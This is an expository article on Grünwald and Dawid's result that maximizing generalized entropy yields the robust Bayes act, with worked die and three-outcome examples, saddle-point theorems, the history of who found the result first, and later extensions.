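# Grünwald and Dawid's link between maximum entropy and robust Bayesian decisions

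## Why maximizing Shannon entropy guards against the worst case

The maximum entropy principle is a rule for choosing a single probability distribution when the available information fits many. It recommends the distribution with the largest entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution leaves the outcome. Robust Bayesian decision theory instead keeps the whole set of possible distributions and looks for the act whose worst-case expected loss is smallest. In *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) showed that these problems, which statisticians had customarily treated as separate, are two sides of one game. They also showed that the link extends beyond Shannon entropy to a wide class of other entropies. The Shannon case is older than their paper and needs only a few lines of algebra.

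### The decision problem

A decision maker must choose an act before learning the outcome x of an uncertain quantity X. The act may be a bet, a guess or a quoted probability distribution, and the loss depends on both the act and the outcome. If the outcomes follow a known distribution P, the usual advice is to minimize expected loss, the average loss weighted by the probabilities under P. Here the decision maker knows only that P lies in a set Γ of candidate distributions. For example, a gambler might know the long-run average of a loaded die but not the probability of each face.

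An act's expected loss varies across the candidate distributions. The Γ-minimax rule finds each act's largest expected loss over the candidate set and selects the act for which this value is smallest. Statisticians call the selected act a robust Bayes act, or Γ-minimax act. The rule guards against the worst distribution in the set, so it is less pessimistic than a rule that guards against the worst single outcome. For example, a die with an average roll of 4.5 can still land on one, but the probability of that is at most 30 percent.

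The problem can be treated as a zero-sum game. Nature picks a distribution from Γ, the decision maker picks an act, and the decision maker's expected loss is Nature's gain. This imagined opponent is a way to represent the worst case and doesn't require believing that Nature is hostile. The max-min value is the largest expected loss Nature can force if the decision maker sees Nature's distribution before acting. The min-max value is the lowest limit on expected loss that the decision maker can guarantee when acting first. The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value, because seeing the opponent's move cannot hurt. When the two values are equal and both players have optimal choices, those choices form a saddle point, at which neither player can gain by changing alone.

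### Log loss and Shannon entropy

Suppose the act is to quote a distribution q over the possible outcomes, and the loss when x occurs is −log q(x), called the log loss. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0 if the forecaster gave the actual outcome probability 1, 0.693 nats if the probability was 1/2, 4.605 nats if it was 1/100, and infinite if it was 0.

In data compression, log loss corresponds to code length. Suppose a code assigns each outcome x a string of κ(x) binary digits, and no string forms the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each one ends. If the code has no superfluous digits, its lengths are the base-2 log losses of the distribution q(x) = 2^(−κ(x)). For four outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the log losses are 1, 2, 3 and 3, and strings of those lengths use 1.75 digits on average. For most distributions, −log₂ q(x)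 is not a whole number, so the correspondence holds only up to rounding.

The Shannon entropy of P is the expected log loss from quoting P itself when P is true:

H(P) = E_P[−log p(X)] = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

When P is true, no quote has a lower expected loss than p. Quoting q gives an expected loss of H(P) + D(P‖q), where D(P‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is never negative because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, so the average of log(q(X)/p(X)) under P is at most zero, and it equals zero only when q = p. This result is called the information inequality. It means that entropy is also the smallest expected log loss anyone can achieve when outcomes follow P.

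In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes made entropy a principle of inference. He advised choosing the distribution with the largest entropy in the candidate set, on the grounds that it adds the least to the given information. With no constraints, this gives the uniform distribution. If the only information is how often each of two events occurs separately, it gives the distribution that makes them independent. People have disputed ever since whether "adding the least" is a good enough reason. The game provides a different kind of reason, based on losses.

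### The proof for known averages

In most applications the information is a mean-value constraint: some quantity T = t(X) has a known average τ, and Γ contains every distribution P with E_P(T) = τ. Grünwald and Dawid give a short proof for this case, with the set of outcomes finite. It starts from a distribution P* with probabilities of the form

p*(x) = exp{α₀ + α t(x)}.

The number α tilts the distribution toward high or low values of t, and α₀ makes the probabilities add up to one. Under mild conditions on τ, some value of α gives P* exactly the required average, so that P* belongs to Γ. (For a die, any average strictly between one and six will do.)

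The log loss of this quote is −α₀ − α t(x), a straight-line function of t(x). Its expectation therefore depends on a distribution only through the average of T, and all the candidates have the same average. For every P in Γ,

E_P[−log p*(X)] = −α₀ − ατ = H(P*).

The last equality holds because P* is one of the candidates, and its expected loss under itself is its entropy. An act with the same expected loss under every candidate is called an equalizer, and the rest of the argument follows from this property.

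P* has the largest entropy of all the candidates. For any candidate P, the entropy H(P) is the smallest expected log loss achievable under P, so it cannot exceed the expected loss from quoting p*, which equals H(P*).

The quote p* is also the robust Bayes act. Any quote q has a worst-case expected loss at least as large as its expected loss under P*, because P* is one of the candidates. By the information inequality, the expected loss under P* is at least H(P*), with equality only if q = p*. So every other quote has a worst case above H(P*), while p* has an expected loss of exactly H(P*) under every distribution in the set. The max-min and min-max values both equal H(P*), and the pair (P*, p*) is a saddle point.

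The argument did not require q to belong to Γ, a freedom that Grünwald and Dawid stress. The decision maker may quote a distribution known to be false if that helps to limit the worst-case loss, but the best quote is still in Γ.

The equalizer argument relies on the constraint being an average, but the result holds more generally. For log loss, the two values agree under very general conditions whenever Γ is closed and convex, meaning it contains its limit points and every mixture of its members. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013) shows why mixtures matter, using an event whose probability is either 0.1 or 0.95. The maximum entropy principle selects 0.1, the less extreme of the two, but quoting 0.1 has an expected loss of about 2.19 nats if the truth is 0.95. Quoting 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693 nats in either case and is the robust act. It also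 maximizes entropy once the set includes all mixtures of the two candidates.

### A die that averages 4.5

The standard illustration comes from lectures Jaynes gave at Brandeis University in 1962 (Penfield, 2003). The problem is to assign probabilities to the next throw of a die when we are told only that it averages 4.5 spots, whereas a fair die averages 3.5.

Here t(x) is the number of spots and τ = 4.5. The solution, which Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, gives to five decimals, is approximately

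(0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240, 0.347)

for one to six spots. Each probability is about 1.449 times the one before it, as the exponential form requires. The log losses consequently fall in equal steps of 0.371 nats, from 2.912 for a one to 1.057 for a six. On that straight line, an average of 4.5 spots means an average loss of 1.614 nats, however the die achieves its average.

Quoting p* gives the same expected log loss for two very different candidates that both average 4.5. If the die shows only fours and fives, each half the time, the expected loss is (1.799 + 1.428)/2 = 1.614. If it shows a one 30 percent of the time and a six otherwise, the expected loss is 0.3 × 2.912 + 0.7 × 1.057 = 1.614. The table compares p* with three other quotes. The "straight-line" quote is a candidate whose probabilities rise evenly from 1/42 for a one to 13/42 for a six.

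| Quote | Loss if half fours, half fives | Loss if 30% ones, 70% sixes | Loss if P* is true | Worst case over Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, p* | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.614 |
| Uniform | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 |
| Straight-line | 1.505 | 1.942 | 1.635 | 1.942 |
| Half fours, half fives | 0.693 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The uniform quote is also an equalizer, so constant loss alone does not make an act robust. The uniform distribution is outside the candidate set because its mean is 3.5, and quoting it ignores the report, which adds an average of 0.178 nats per throw to the loss from quoting p*. The straight-line quote has a lower loss than p* if the die shows only fours and fives, but a higher loss under some other candidates. The last quote bets on one candidate and does very well if that candidate is right, but its loss can be ruinous otherwise.

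p* may still be a poor description of the die. Lecture slides from CWI, the research institute in Amsterdam where Grünwald works, use the die that rolls half fours and half fives to warn students that the maximum entropy solution need not be the true distribution and is never more than a rather wild first guess. The theorem guarantees only the expected loss, which is the same for every candidate distribution, so a forecaster who quotes p* and wrongly believes it will still predict that loss correctly.

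The guarantee also applies to a gambler's capital. Grünwald describes a gambler who divides all available capital among the outcomes in the proportions q(x), at equal odds, and reinvests everything after each round. This is called Kelly gambling. After many rounds, the strategy with the highest expected value of log q(X) almost surely leaves the gambler exponentially richer than any other strategy would. If a winning ticket on the die pays six times its price, betting in the proportions p* makes capital grow at a long-run rate of log 6 − 1.614 = 0.178 nats a round, or nearly 20 percent, whichever candidate distribution is true, and no other division of the capital guarantees as high a rate.

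The argument so far assumes a known expectation, but in practice people observe the average of n throws. Grünwald analyzed a version of the game in which Nature chooses an individual sequence that meets the constraint and the decision maker does not know its length in advance. The maximum entropy distribution p* still has the smallest worst-case loss per throw. For the total loss, whether another method of prediction can beat p* on every sufficiently long sequence that satisfies the constraint depends on how many averages the constraint fixes. With one or two, as for the die, no method can. With three or more, some method does, by a margin that grows like log n. This weakens the guarantee for the total loss but not for the loss per throw, because the margin per throw shrinks to zero.

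### Who had the result first

Grünwald and Dawid generalized the log-loss case about a quarter of a century after it appeared, and they credit it to the Danish mathematician Flemming Topsøe. His *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques* (1979) describes a game in which an observer may choose any code, while nature must choose a distribution consistent with what the observer knows about a physical system. The observer's loss is the average code length. Topsøe called equalizers cost-stable codes and showed how searching for them leads to the exponential form.

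Topsøe also considered infinite sets of outcomes. For any convex candidate set with bounded entropies, the game has a value equal to their least upper bound, and the observer has exactly one optimal code. Nature, however, may have no optimal distribution. In one example with infinitely many energy levels, no candidate attains the bound once the prescribed average energy exceeds about 2.99. The optimal code then corresponds to a distribution whose average energy is too low to satisfy the constraint. The decision maker's best quote is therefore always in the candidate set in the finite case above, but with infinitely many outcomes it may be only a limit of candidates.

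In 1977, E. Pfaffelhuber published a paper on an information-theoretic game connected with maximum entropy. Topsøe published an article in Danish on the same idea in 1978, and the bibliography of *Game Theoretical Equilibrium, Maximum Entropy and Minimum Information Discrimination* (Topsøe, 1993) lists it. In *A Quantitative Theory of Cognition with Applications*, Topsøe (2014) says that the two worked independently and that later authors often overlooked both, and reports learning of Pfaffelhuber's paper only about fifteen years earlier.

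Others also reached this result. Doyle's *Why maximize entropy?* (1982), an informal note that cites neither of them, sets up a game against God in which the player pays according to how surprising the outcome is. Doyle at first required the player to quote a distribution from the candidate set, but added two days later that there was no reason for this limit. Peter Walley's 1991 book on imprecise probabilities and Grünwald's 1998 thesis also contain the result. Grünwald still called the game-theoretic justification novel in a paper on Kelly gambling written before the work with Dawid appeared.

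All these versions depend on the logarithm, which suits someone who compresses data or reinvests winnings. Someone else might instead have to guess the next face of the die, losing 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Under p* the best guess is six, with an expected loss of 0.653, but if the die shows only fours and fives, that guess is always wrong. The guarantee for log loss therefore does not carry over to an act chosen under another loss. Grünwald and Dawid mainly ask what, if anything, replaces Shannon entropy for other losses.

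## How a loss function defines an entropy, and when maximizing it gives the robust act

The Shannon entropy of a distribution is the smallest expected log loss anyone can achieve when outcomes follow it. The same definition works for any other loss. Write L(x, a) for the loss from act a when outcome x occurs, and L(P, a) for its average when outcomes follow P. The generalized entropy of P is

H(P) = inf_a L(P, a),

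the greatest lower bound of the expected loss over all available acts. It measures how much a decision maker must still expect to lose when P is known and the decision maker makes the best use of it. An act that attains the bound is a Bayes act against P. Randomizing cannot lower the bound, because the expected loss of a randomized act is an average over the acts it mixes, and an average is never below its smallest member.

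Generalized entropy is always concave, meaning the entropy of a mixture of two distributions is at least the average of their entropies, weighted in the same way. To see why, suppose that a hidden coin toss decides whether outcomes follow P or Q. A decision maker who cannot see the toss must use one act for both cases, and that act's expected loss is at least H(P) in one case and at least H(Q) in the other. On a graph, the expected loss of each act is a straight line (or a plane, with more than two outcomes), and the entropy is the lower edge of all these lines.

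It follows that information never raises entropy on average. A single observation can still raise it, and *Changes in Utility as Information* says that people often become more uncertain after learning something.

### Three entropies besides Shannon's

For the Brier score, the expected loss from quoting q when outcomes follow P is

Σ q(x)² − 2 Σ p(x) q(x) + 1 = ‖p − q‖² + 1 − Σ p(x)².

Only the squared distance ‖p − q‖² depends on the quoted distribution q, and it is zero when q = p, so the Brier entropy is 1 − Σ p(x)².

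Under zero-one loss, the expected loss of a guess is the probability that it is wrong. The best guess is the most probable outcome, so the entropy is 1 − p_max, where p_max is that outcome's probability.

Under squared error, the act is a number a and the loss is (x − a)². The best act is the mean of P, so the entropy is the variance.

The table gives these entropies for a fair die and for three of the distributions with an average of 4.5 from the previous section.

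| Distribution | Shannon | Brier | Zero-one | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half fours, half fives | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.25 |
| 30% ones, 70% sixes | 0.611 | 0.420 | 0.300 | 5.25 |
| Maximum Shannon entropy, p* | 1.614 | 0.772 | 0.653 | 2.30 |
| Fair die | 1.792 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 2.92 |

The die that shows only ones and sixes has the lowest entropy of the four dice by the Shannon, Brier and zero-one measures, but the highest variance. A guess at the face will often be right, but any guess does badly under squared-error loss because every number is far from a one or far from a six. The loss therefore determines which distribution counts as most uncertain.

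### From decisions to scoring rules and back

Any decision problem with Bayes acts can become a problem of quoting probabilities. Suppose the decision maker quotes a distribution Q, and an assistant carries out a Bayes act a_Q against it. The decision maker then bears the loss

S(x, Q) = L(x, a_Q).

When outcomes follow P, quoting P leads to the best act under P, so S is a proper scoring rule with the same entropy as the original loss.

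*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) used this construction to repair scores that reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster quotes a probability p of rain and loses 1 − p if it rains and p if it does not. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.42 for an honest quote but only 0.3 for a quote of 1. The Bayes act is always to quote 0 or 1. If the quote is rounded this way before it is scored, the forecaster faces zero-one loss and no longer gains by exaggerating. The repaired score is proper but not strictly proper, since quotes of 0.7 and 0.9 both round to 1 and so receive the same loss.

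This example also shows why the definition of entropy has to use the best act. The honest forecaster's expected loss under the original score is 2p(1 − p), which is the Brier entropy for two outcomes. This function is concave, as an entropy must be, but the original score is improper, and its true entropy is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

The construction fails if there is no Bayes act. Suppose a forecaster quotes a mean μ and a variance σ² and loses (x − μ)²/σ². Quoting a larger variance always reduces the expected loss, so there is no best quote unless the rules cap the variance.

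It is also possible to start with a concave function H and find a scoring rule for it. For finitely many outcomes, take a plane that touches the graph of H at q and otherwise lies on or above it. The loss for outcome x is the height of this plane at the distribution that gives x probability 1. In symbols,

S(x, Q) = H(q) + ∇H(q)·(δ^x − q),

where ∇H(q) is the slope of the plane and δ^x has a 1 for outcome x and 0 elsewhere. The expected loss when outcomes follow P is the height of the same plane at p. It is never below H(p), and quoting P attains H(p), so the score is proper. The gap between the plane and the graph at p is the regret from quoting Q, known in this setting as a Bregman divergence.

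For two outcomes, the plane is a tangent line. Suppose H(p) = 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of rain, and the forecast is q = 0.7. The tangent at q has height 0.42 and slope −0.8, so it reaches 0.18 at p = 1 and 0.98 at p = 0. These are the Brier scores of the forecast when it rains (0.3² + 0.3²) and when it stays dry (0.7² + 0.7²). If the graph of H has a corner, more than one line touches it there, and the scoring rule depends on which line one chooses.

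Most of these ideas are older than the 2004 paper. Grünwald and Dawid credit Morris DeGroot with proposing concave functions as general measures of uncertainty in 1962. DeGroot also discussed the converse for finitely many outcomes, that every suitably regular concave function comes from some decision problem. John McCarthy characterized proper scoring rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956, according to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery extended the characterization to general outcome spaces in 2007. Grünwald and Dawid describe their main contribution as combining generalized entropy with the robust interpretation of maximum entropy.

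### The saddle-point theorem

A saddle point consists of a distribution P* in the candidate set Γ and an act a*, with a finite expected loss H* = L(P*, a*), such that

- L(P*, a*) ≤ L(P*, a) for every act a, and
- L(P, a*) ≤ L(P*, a*) for every candidate P.

The first condition means that the decision maker cannot gain by changing only a*, and the second means that Nature cannot gain by changing only P*. By Theorem 4.1 of the paper, at any saddle point, P* maximizes the generalized entropy over Γ and a* is a robust Bayes act.

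By the first condition, a* is a Bayes act against P*, so H(P*) = H*. For any candidate P, the entropy H(P) is at most L(P, a*), because H(P) is the lowest expected loss any act can achieve under P. By the second condition, L(P, a*) is at most H*. So no candidate has more entropy than P*.

The second condition also means that the worst-case expected loss of a* is H*. Any other act a has a worst-case expected loss of at least L(P*, a), because P* is one of the candidates, and L(P*, a) is at least H* by the first condition. So no act has a lower worst-case expected loss than a*.

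The proof uses neither logarithms nor known averages. In the log-loss proof, a* was an equalizer, so the second condition held with equality. In general, a* may have a lower expected loss under some candidates than under others. Suppose we know only that X lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is squared error. The entropy is then the variance, which is largest when X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The Bayes act against that distribution, P*, is to guess 1/2. Its expected loss is 1/4 under P* and cannot be higher under any other candidate, since no outcome is more than 1/2 away from the guess. This is a saddle point even though the guess is not an equalizer, since its loss is zero if X is always 1/2. The maximizing distribution also depends on the loss, since Shannon entropy on this interval is largest for the uniform distribution.

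A partial converse also holds. If the max-min and min-max values are equal and finite, any entropy maximizer and any robust act together form a saddle point. For a strictly proper score such as the Brier score, the only Bayes act against P* is to quote P*. So if a saddle point exists, maximizing the entropy gives P*, and quoting P* is the robust act.

### When a saddle point exists

The simplest existence result, Theorem 5.1, covers finitely many outcomes, a bounded loss and a closed, convex candidate set. Under these conditions the max-min and min-max values agree, and some candidate attains the largest entropy. The theorem is a variant of John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem.

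The theorem does not guarantee that a robust act exists. Suppose there is an act for every positive whole number n, and act n has a loss of 1/n whatever happens. Both values of the game are 0, but no act achieves a loss of 0. Theorem 5.2 excludes such cases by requiring the risk set to be closed, which ensures that a robust act exists. Each act, randomized or not, has a list of losses, one for each outcome, and the risk set contains all these lists. The risk set is always closed when the decision maker has only finitely many acts to choose from or randomize over. The candidate set must still be convex but need not be closed. If it is not closed, P* may be only a limit of candidates.

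With infinitely many outcomes, the probability in a sequence of candidate distributions can shift further and further out, leaving the sequence with no distribution as its limit. Theorem 6.1 therefore requires the candidate set to be tight as well as convex and closed. On the real line, tightness means that for any small ε, a single bounded interval holds more than 1 − ε of the probability under every candidate. The loss from each act must also be bounded above, and its value at any outcome must not be lower than the limit of its values at nearby outcomes. Under these conditions, the two values agree and an entropy maximizer exists.

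Log loss does not satisfy these conditions, because a quote may give some outcomes probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Grünwald and Dawid offer several replacements for unbounded losses, including Theorem 6.2, which assumes that the entropy has a maximizer P* and is smooth there. The argument uses the line from any candidate P to P*, extended slightly past P*, outside the candidate set if necessary. Along this line, the expected loss of the Bayes act against P* is linear, is never below the entropy, and equals it at P*. If the entropy has a well-defined slope at P*, the graph of the expected loss must be its tangent there. The entropy does not rise from P* toward P, so the tangent does not rise either. The expected loss under P is therefore at most H(P*), and the second saddle-point condition holds.

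Theorem 6.3 replaces smoothness with a form of continuity. Roughly, when a sequence of candidates converges, then under every candidate, a Bayes act against the limit must have an expected loss no higher than the Bayes acts along the sequence have in the limit. Theorem 6.4 covers cases where the entropies have a finite upper bound that no candidate reaches. If the candidate set is also tight, a robust act still exists and its worst-case loss equals that bound.

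The appendix shows that log loss meets the required conditions when there are countably many outcomes and the entropies are finite, and also when the decision maker quotes densities relative to a fixed probability distribution. Log loss does not need the tightness assumption. The Shannon entropy of an equal mixture of two distributions exceeds the average of their entropies by an amount that grows with the distance between them. Two candidates whose entropies are close to the upper bound must therefore be close to each other, or their mixture's entropy would exceed the bound. So any sequence of candidates whose entropies approach the bound has a limit.

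### Three ways to get the wrong act

If the candidate set is not convex, there may be no saddle point. Suppose the only candidates for two outcomes are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the loss is the Brier score. Both candidates have the maximum entropy, 0.18. But a decision maker who quotes one of them when the other is true has an expected loss of 1.46. Quoting (0.5, 0.5) gives an expected loss of 0.5 under either candidate, which is the lowest worst-case loss of any quote. There is no saddle point because the max-min value is 0.18 and the min-max value is 0.5.

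Adding all mixtures of the candidate distributions closes this gap, as in the log-loss example with probabilities 0.1 and 0.95. The robust act stays the same, because the expected loss under a mixture is an average of the expected losses under its parts. A decision maker with a non-convex candidate set can therefore include the mixtures before maximizing entropy, even if none of them could be the true distribution.

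Maximizing entropy can fail to identify the robust act even when a saddle point exists, because P* may have several Bayes acts. One example is guessing the toss of a coin of unknown bias under zero-one loss. The entropy is the smaller of the probabilities of heads and tails, so the fair coin maximizes it. Every way of guessing is a Bayes act against a fair coin, since any guess is wrong half the time. But always guessing heads is wrong every time if the coin only lands tails. Guessing heads with probability r has a worst-case expected loss equal to the larger of r and 1 − r, so the only robust act is to guess heads with probability 1/2. Grünwald and Dawid write that finding the maximum entropy distribution is "of no help whatsoever" in this case.

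The graph of this entropy is shaped like a tent, with its corner at the fair coin. The expected loss of every guessing strategy is a straight line through that corner. Only the line for the even random guess is level, and the others rise above 1/2 on one side. The smoothness condition in Theorem 6.2 rules out such corners. The Brier entropy of a coin has a rounded top with only one tangent there, so quoting a probability of 1/2 is the only Bayes act against the fair coin and is also robust.

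With continuous outcomes, ties between Bayes acts can arise from details that statisticians normally ignore. Suppose the candidates are all distributions on the real line with mean 0 and variance 1, and the decision maker quotes a density under log loss. The standard normal distribution has the largest entropy, and its usual density is a robust act, with an expected loss of about 1.419 nats under every candidate. If that density is halved at the two points −1 and 1, it is still a Bayes act against the normal distribution, which gives those points zero probability. But the altered density is not robust, because its expected loss is higher by log 2, or about 0.693 nats, under the candidate that puts probability 1/2 on each point.

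In this problem a density is robust only if it is nowhere below the usual formula. The usual density stays robust if it is raised at isolated points, since its total area is still one. If the candidate set excludes distributions that give positive probability to single points, any change at isolated points is harmless, because the changed density has the same expected loss as the usual one under every candidate. None of the theorems for infinite outcome spaces covers the problem when point masses are allowed, but the usual density is still robust by the equalizer argument of the previous section, because it has an exponential form.

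### Matrices and logical sentences

*The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) extends the result from probability distributions to density matrices, which are symmetric matrices with nonnegative eigenvalues that add up to one. Physicists use them to describe quantum states. The von Neumann entropy of a density matrix ρ is the Shannon entropy of its eigenvalues. If the decision maker quotes a matrix σ and loses −Tr(ρ log σ), where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, the smallest achievable loss is the von Neumann entropy of ρ. Wu and Farnia proved that a saddle point exists when the candidate set is convex and compact and all eigenvalues are at least some fixed positive number, which keeps the loss finite. They also found a matrix version of the equalizer argument for linear constraints.

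Their applications are in machine learning, where a table of similarities between data points becomes a density matrix after rescaling. If some similarities are missing, the principle is to fill them in with the values that maximize entropy. In another application, they combined four pretrained image models using the weights that maximized entropy. A simple classifier using the combination reached 85.1 percent accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs, compared with 81.8 percent for the best single model. This comparison does not show how much of the gain came from these particular weights and how much came from combining models. In addition, the theorem bounds a loss rather than classification accuracy.

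A discussion on the online forum LessWrong used a similar game to study how to assign probabilities to logical sentences that a theory leaves undecided. An adversary picks a model of the theory, which settles every sentence as true or false. The score is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the probabilities assigned to the correct answers, and the aim is to make the worst score as high as possible. A later post, *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score*, gives the full proof that exactly one assignment does this and that it is coherent, meaning that it corresponds to a probability distribution over models. Coherence follows without being assumed, as did the log-loss quote's membership in the candidate set.

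A commenter on the original post suggested that the treatment of equalizers in Grünwald and Dawid's paper might help with a conjecture that the best assignment scores the same in every model. The post's author skimmed the paper and replied that it seemed to deal only with finite spaces, where the conjecture is easy. The paper's later theorems do cover infinite spaces, but they establish saddle points, which need not involve equalizers. If this game has a saddle point, the best assignment receives its worst score in almost every model, as weighted by Nature's distribution P*, but it could do better in models to which P* gives no weight. *Worst Case Bayes Open Problems* lists the conjecture as unresolved, though its author expects it to be true.

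## Finding the robust act when only averages are known

The theorems of the previous section show that a robust act exists, but not how to find it. Grünwald and Dawid give a practical method for finding it when the candidate set consists of every distribution that gives a quantity T = t(X) a known average τ. The method generalizes the die calculation, in which the log loss of the best quote was a straight-line function of the number of spots.

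### Looking for a loss on a straight line

Suppose the loss from some act a has the form

L(x, a) = β₀ + β t(x)

for every outcome x, where β₀ and β are fixed numbers. As in the log-loss proof, the expected loss is then the same under every candidate, here β₀ + βτ, and the act is an equalizer.

The uniform quote for the die was also an equalizer but was not robust, so we need one more condition, that the act is a Bayes act against some candidate P*. The act and P* then form a saddle point, so the act is robust and P* has the largest entropy in the set. This is Theorem 7.1 of the paper. If several averages are known, the formula has one β term for each.

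With a proper score, the task is to find a distribution that has the required average and whose own score is linear in t(x). For log loss, this distribution has the exponential form. For the Brier score, the loss from quoting q is 1 − 2q(x) + Σ q(y)². Only the term −2q(x) depends on the outcome, so the probabilities themselves must be linear in t(x), with q(x) = α₀ + α t(x). The coefficients solve two linear equations, which require the probabilities to add up to one and the average of t(x) to be τ.

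Grünwald and Dawid work through the case of three outcomes, −1, 0 and 1, with T equal to the outcome itself. If the average is 0.25, the probability of 1 must exceed the probability of −1 by 0.25, so every candidate distribution has the form (s, 0.75 − 2s, 0.25 + s) for some s between 0 and 0.375. The table shows the solutions for three losses.

| Loss | Entropy maximizer | Robust act | Losses at −1, 0 and 1 | Expected loss under every candidate |
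|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (0.208, 0.333, 0.458) | Quote the maximizer | 0.948, 0.698, 0.448 | 0.635 |
| Log | (0.216, 0.318, 0.466) | Quote the maximizer | 1.531, 1.147, 0.763 | 1.051 |
| Zero-one | (0.167, 0.417, 0.417) | Guess 0 with probability 1/3, otherwise 1 | 1, 0.667, 0.333 | 0.583 |

In each row the losses fall in equal steps, as the method requires. For the Brier score, the coefficients are β₀ = 2/3 + τ²/2 and β = −τ. (The running text of the example has τ²/3 in the formula for β₀, which is a slip. The paper's table has the correct value.)

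Under zero-one loss, the entropy is 1 − p_max, so the maximizer makes the largest probability as small as possible, which happens when 0 and 1 are equally likely. Guessing 0 and guessing 1 are then both Bayes acts against the maximizer, and so is any random choice between them. Only one of these acts meets the straight-line condition. If the decision maker guesses 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise, the losses at −1, 0 and 1 are 1, 1 − r and r, which fall in equal steps only if r = 1/3. Always guessing 1 is just as good against the maximizer, but its expected loss is 0.75 under the candidate (0, 0.75, 0.25). Always guessing 0 is wrong every time under (0.375, 0, 0.625). Maximizing entropy still rules out guessing −1 here, whereas it ruled out nothing for the coin of unknown bias.

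Let h(τ), which Grünwald and Dawid call the specific entropy, be the largest entropy available when the average is τ. The coefficient β is the slope of h wherever that slope exists, so it measures how much the guaranteed loss changes when the known average changes slightly. It also determines how much the loss changes when the reported average is wrong. If the decision maker believes the average is 0.25 but it is really 0.15, the Brier loss from the quote in the table is 0.698 − 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.660 instead of the expected 0.635.

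### When an outcome drops out

The straight-line recipe can produce negative probabilities. At an average of 0.8, the Brier formula gives (−0.067, 0.333, 0.733). In this example, the formula works only for averages between −2/3 and 2/3.

The remedy is to leave out some outcomes, solve the problem on the rest, and keep the valid solution with the largest entropy. Outcomes 0 and 1 alone give (0, 0.2, 0.8), with a Brier entropy of 0.32, while −1 and 1 alone give (0.1, 0, 0.9), with an entropy of 0.18. The robust act is therefore to quote (0, 0.2, 0.8), even though −1 remains possible.

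To see why this is safe, consider the losses from that quote: 1.68 at −1, 1.28 at 0 and 0.08 at 1. The line through the losses at 0 and 1 would reach 2.48 at −1, so the actual loss there is well below the line. In general, an act is robust if

- it is a Bayes act against a candidate P*,
- its loss is on a line β₀ + β t(x) at every outcome to which P* gives positive probability, and
- its loss is on or below that line at every other outcome.

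The act's expected loss is then β₀ + βτ under P* and no higher under any other candidate. Theorem 7.2 is a partial converse. Under mild conditions, every saddle point has this form unless τ is at the edge of its possible range.

An act whose loss falls below the line somewhere need not be an equalizer. The quote (0, 0.2, 0.8) has an expected loss of 0.32 if it is the true distribution, but only 0.24 if the true distribution is (0.1, 0, 0.9). Under log loss, the robust quote never gives an outcome zero probability when the average is strictly between −1 and 1, because a quote of zero for a possible outcome risks an infinite loss. When the average is 0.8, the robust quote under log loss is about (0.026, 0.147, 0.826).

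The same conditions determine how to guess the next face of the die that averages 4.5. The distribution with the largest zero-one entropy gives probability 1/4 to each of the faces three, four, five and six. One robust act is to guess these faces with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The probability of guessing face x is then at least 0.1x − 0.2, so the chance of being right is at least 0.1 × 4.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 under every distribution with mean 4.5. No act can guarantee more, because any guess has at most a 1/4 chance of being right when the four faces are equally likely. Choosing evenly among the four faces is also a Bayes act against the maximizer, but it is not robust, because it is right only 17.5 percent of the time if the die shows 30 percent ones and 70 percent sixes.

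### Generalized exponential families

As the average τ varies, the entropy maximizers form a family of distributions. For log loss, this is the ordinary exponential family, which includes many standard statistical distributions, plus any maximizers at the extreme averages. For any other loss, Grünwald and Dawid define a *generalized exponential family* as the set of distributions that maximize that loss's entropy at some possible value of τ.

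With three outcomes, these families can be drawn as paths in a triangle whose corners are the three certain outcomes. All the paths run from certainty of −1 to certainty of 1. The log-loss path is a smooth curve. The Brier path follows one edge of the triangle to (2/3, 1/3, 0), crosses the interior in a straight line to (0, 1/3, 2/3), and follows another edge to the end. The zero-one path is also made of straight pieces, and it bends at (1/2, 1/2, 0), the uniform distribution and (0, 1/2, 1/2).

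Statisticians usually fit an ordinary exponential family by choosing the member whose average of T matches the average in the data. This member also has the lowest average log loss on the data, which makes it the maximum likelihood estimate. Theorem 7.3 extends this result to other losses if each competing member's loss is linear in T on the outcomes that occur in the data.

Otherwise, another member can have a lower average loss on the data than the matching one, as can happen with the Brier score. Suppose 10 percent of the observations are −1 and 90 percent are 1, so the average is 0.8. The matching member, (0, 0.2, 0.8), has an average loss of 0.24 on these data, while the member for an average of 0.95, (0, 0.05, 0.95), has an average loss of 0.195. Grünwald and Dawid give the mirror image of this example. The matching member is still the robust act when only the average is known, though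 someone who has seen the full data can do better.

### Starting from a reference distribution

Sometimes a decision maker already has a distribution in use and wants to revise it to fit a new average. Let P₀ be this reference distribution, and measure each act by its *relative loss*: its loss minus the loss from quoting P₀. The smallest expected relative loss under P is

H₀(P) = H(P) − S(P, P₀) = −d(P, P₀),

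where S(P, P₀) is the expected loss from quoting P₀ when outcomes follow P, and d is the divergence. Maximizing this relative entropy is therefore the same as finding the candidate with the smallest divergence from P₀. For log loss, it means minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Jaynes used the name "relative entropy" for that divergence itself, so in his terminology one minimizes relative entropy, while Grünwald and Dawid maximize it.

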